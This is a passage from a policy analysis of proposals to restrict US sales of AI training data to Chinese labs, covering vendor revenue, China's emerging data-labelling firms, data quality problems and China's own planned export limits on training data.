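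Lost revenue is a weak objection for Mercor and a stronger one for AfterQuery, if the reported figures are right. Roko's Basilisk argues that Chinese demand supports part of the vendors' business because ready-made datasets have the best margins, but customers who provide 1% or 2% of Mercor's revenue cannot be supporting much of its business. Vendors can also refuse such sales, as Scale AI did in 2024 when it turned down a deal with ByteDance on national security grounds, though its competitors continued to sell.

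The data consultant Sean Cai told Forbes that restrictions would harm American open-source developers. Only the two or three richest labs could afford to build their own networks of experts. Smaller developers depend on vendors, which spread the cost of a ready-made dataset over all its buyers. With fewer buyers, the price for each could rise. This is plausible, but the $500 million figure is too uncertain to support an estimate of any increase.

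### China's own data companies

A ban could also encourage China to build its own data industry, as chip controls have encouraged it to make chips. That industry is already growing quickly without a ban. In September 2026, UniPat, then less than a year old, was reportedly in talks to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. According to Huxiu, Alibaba was to lead the investment, with Tencent and Sequoia's former Chinese arm taking part. UniPat's founder, Li Kuan, had worked on post-training and synthetic data at Alibaba. Former employees of ByteDance and the Chinese lab MiniMax have started similar companies, bringing knowledge of what labs need.

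Feng (2025) reported for NPR on a company in northeastern China whose roughly 60 employees labelled maps of Chinese streets. Newer companies instead build sandboxes, write rubrics and recruit experts. A record of how someone used a piece of software now sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a record of a complete piece of work sells for about 10,000 yuan ($1,400). American labs pay similar prices per task, so Chinese labs are evidently willing to pay for good material.

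Huxiu reports that ByteDance once got its training data mainly from its own apps and staff but now buys data worldwide on a large scale, partly because little good public text remains to train on. In August 2026 the company gave this work to a new department that ranks alongside its main AI research team.

Quality is the main weakness. Huxiu describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several subcontractors, leaving the workers only 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. They labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest. Some data companies also sell labs practice questions closely matched to well-known benchmarks, which raise scores without making the model much more useful. American vendors have quality problems too, but buyers in China may find it harder to tell good suppliers from bad ones.

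A ban would probably set Chinese labs back most in fields where they need experts they cannot easily recruit at home, such as American corporate law. It would matter much less in coding, because public pipelines already produce hundreds of thousands of tasks. The most specific sale ChinaTalk found was of software-engineering environments to Alibaba, whose Qwen Team had already made about 800,000 coding tasks of its own. Any advantage from a broader ban would also shrink as Chinese suppliers improved. In the spring of 2026, Kannegieter already described America's lead in specialized data as rapidly vanishing.

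These doubts favour a narrow rule over the broad one Dagher proposes. The government has the best case for restricting tasks that contain working attacks or expert guidance on dangerous biology, because that content is itself harmful. It could also require vendors to give it confidential reports of their sales to Chinese developers. That would show what Chinese labs buy and how much they spend, which Forbes and ChinaTalk could only estimate or piece together.

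### China's plans to restrict exports

China is considering limits of its own. Its commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai's models, about stopping key training data from leaving the country. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk says this is part of wider talks about restricting foreign access to China's best models. It also says the government has concluded that expert training data should be controlled, but the talks it describes have produced only proposals so far.

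The ministry can already act through its catalogue of technologies that companies may not export without permission. In 2020, while the United States was pressing for TikTok's sale, the ministry added the kind of recommendation algorithm that the app uses. China's data laws also require a security review before a company sends "important data" abroad.

Dagher and the newsletter both treat the consultation as evidence that training data is strategically valuable. The consultation may reflect that belief among Chinese officials, but they could also want bargaining power or be responding to American controls. The effect would depend on whether the limits covered public releases. American labs are not known to buy much from Chinese data companies, so a ban on private sales might hardly affect them. But Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 partly on web-research questions that Z.ai had published.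 If Chinese labs had to stop releasing such datasets, small developers in other countries would lose a free source of tasks.
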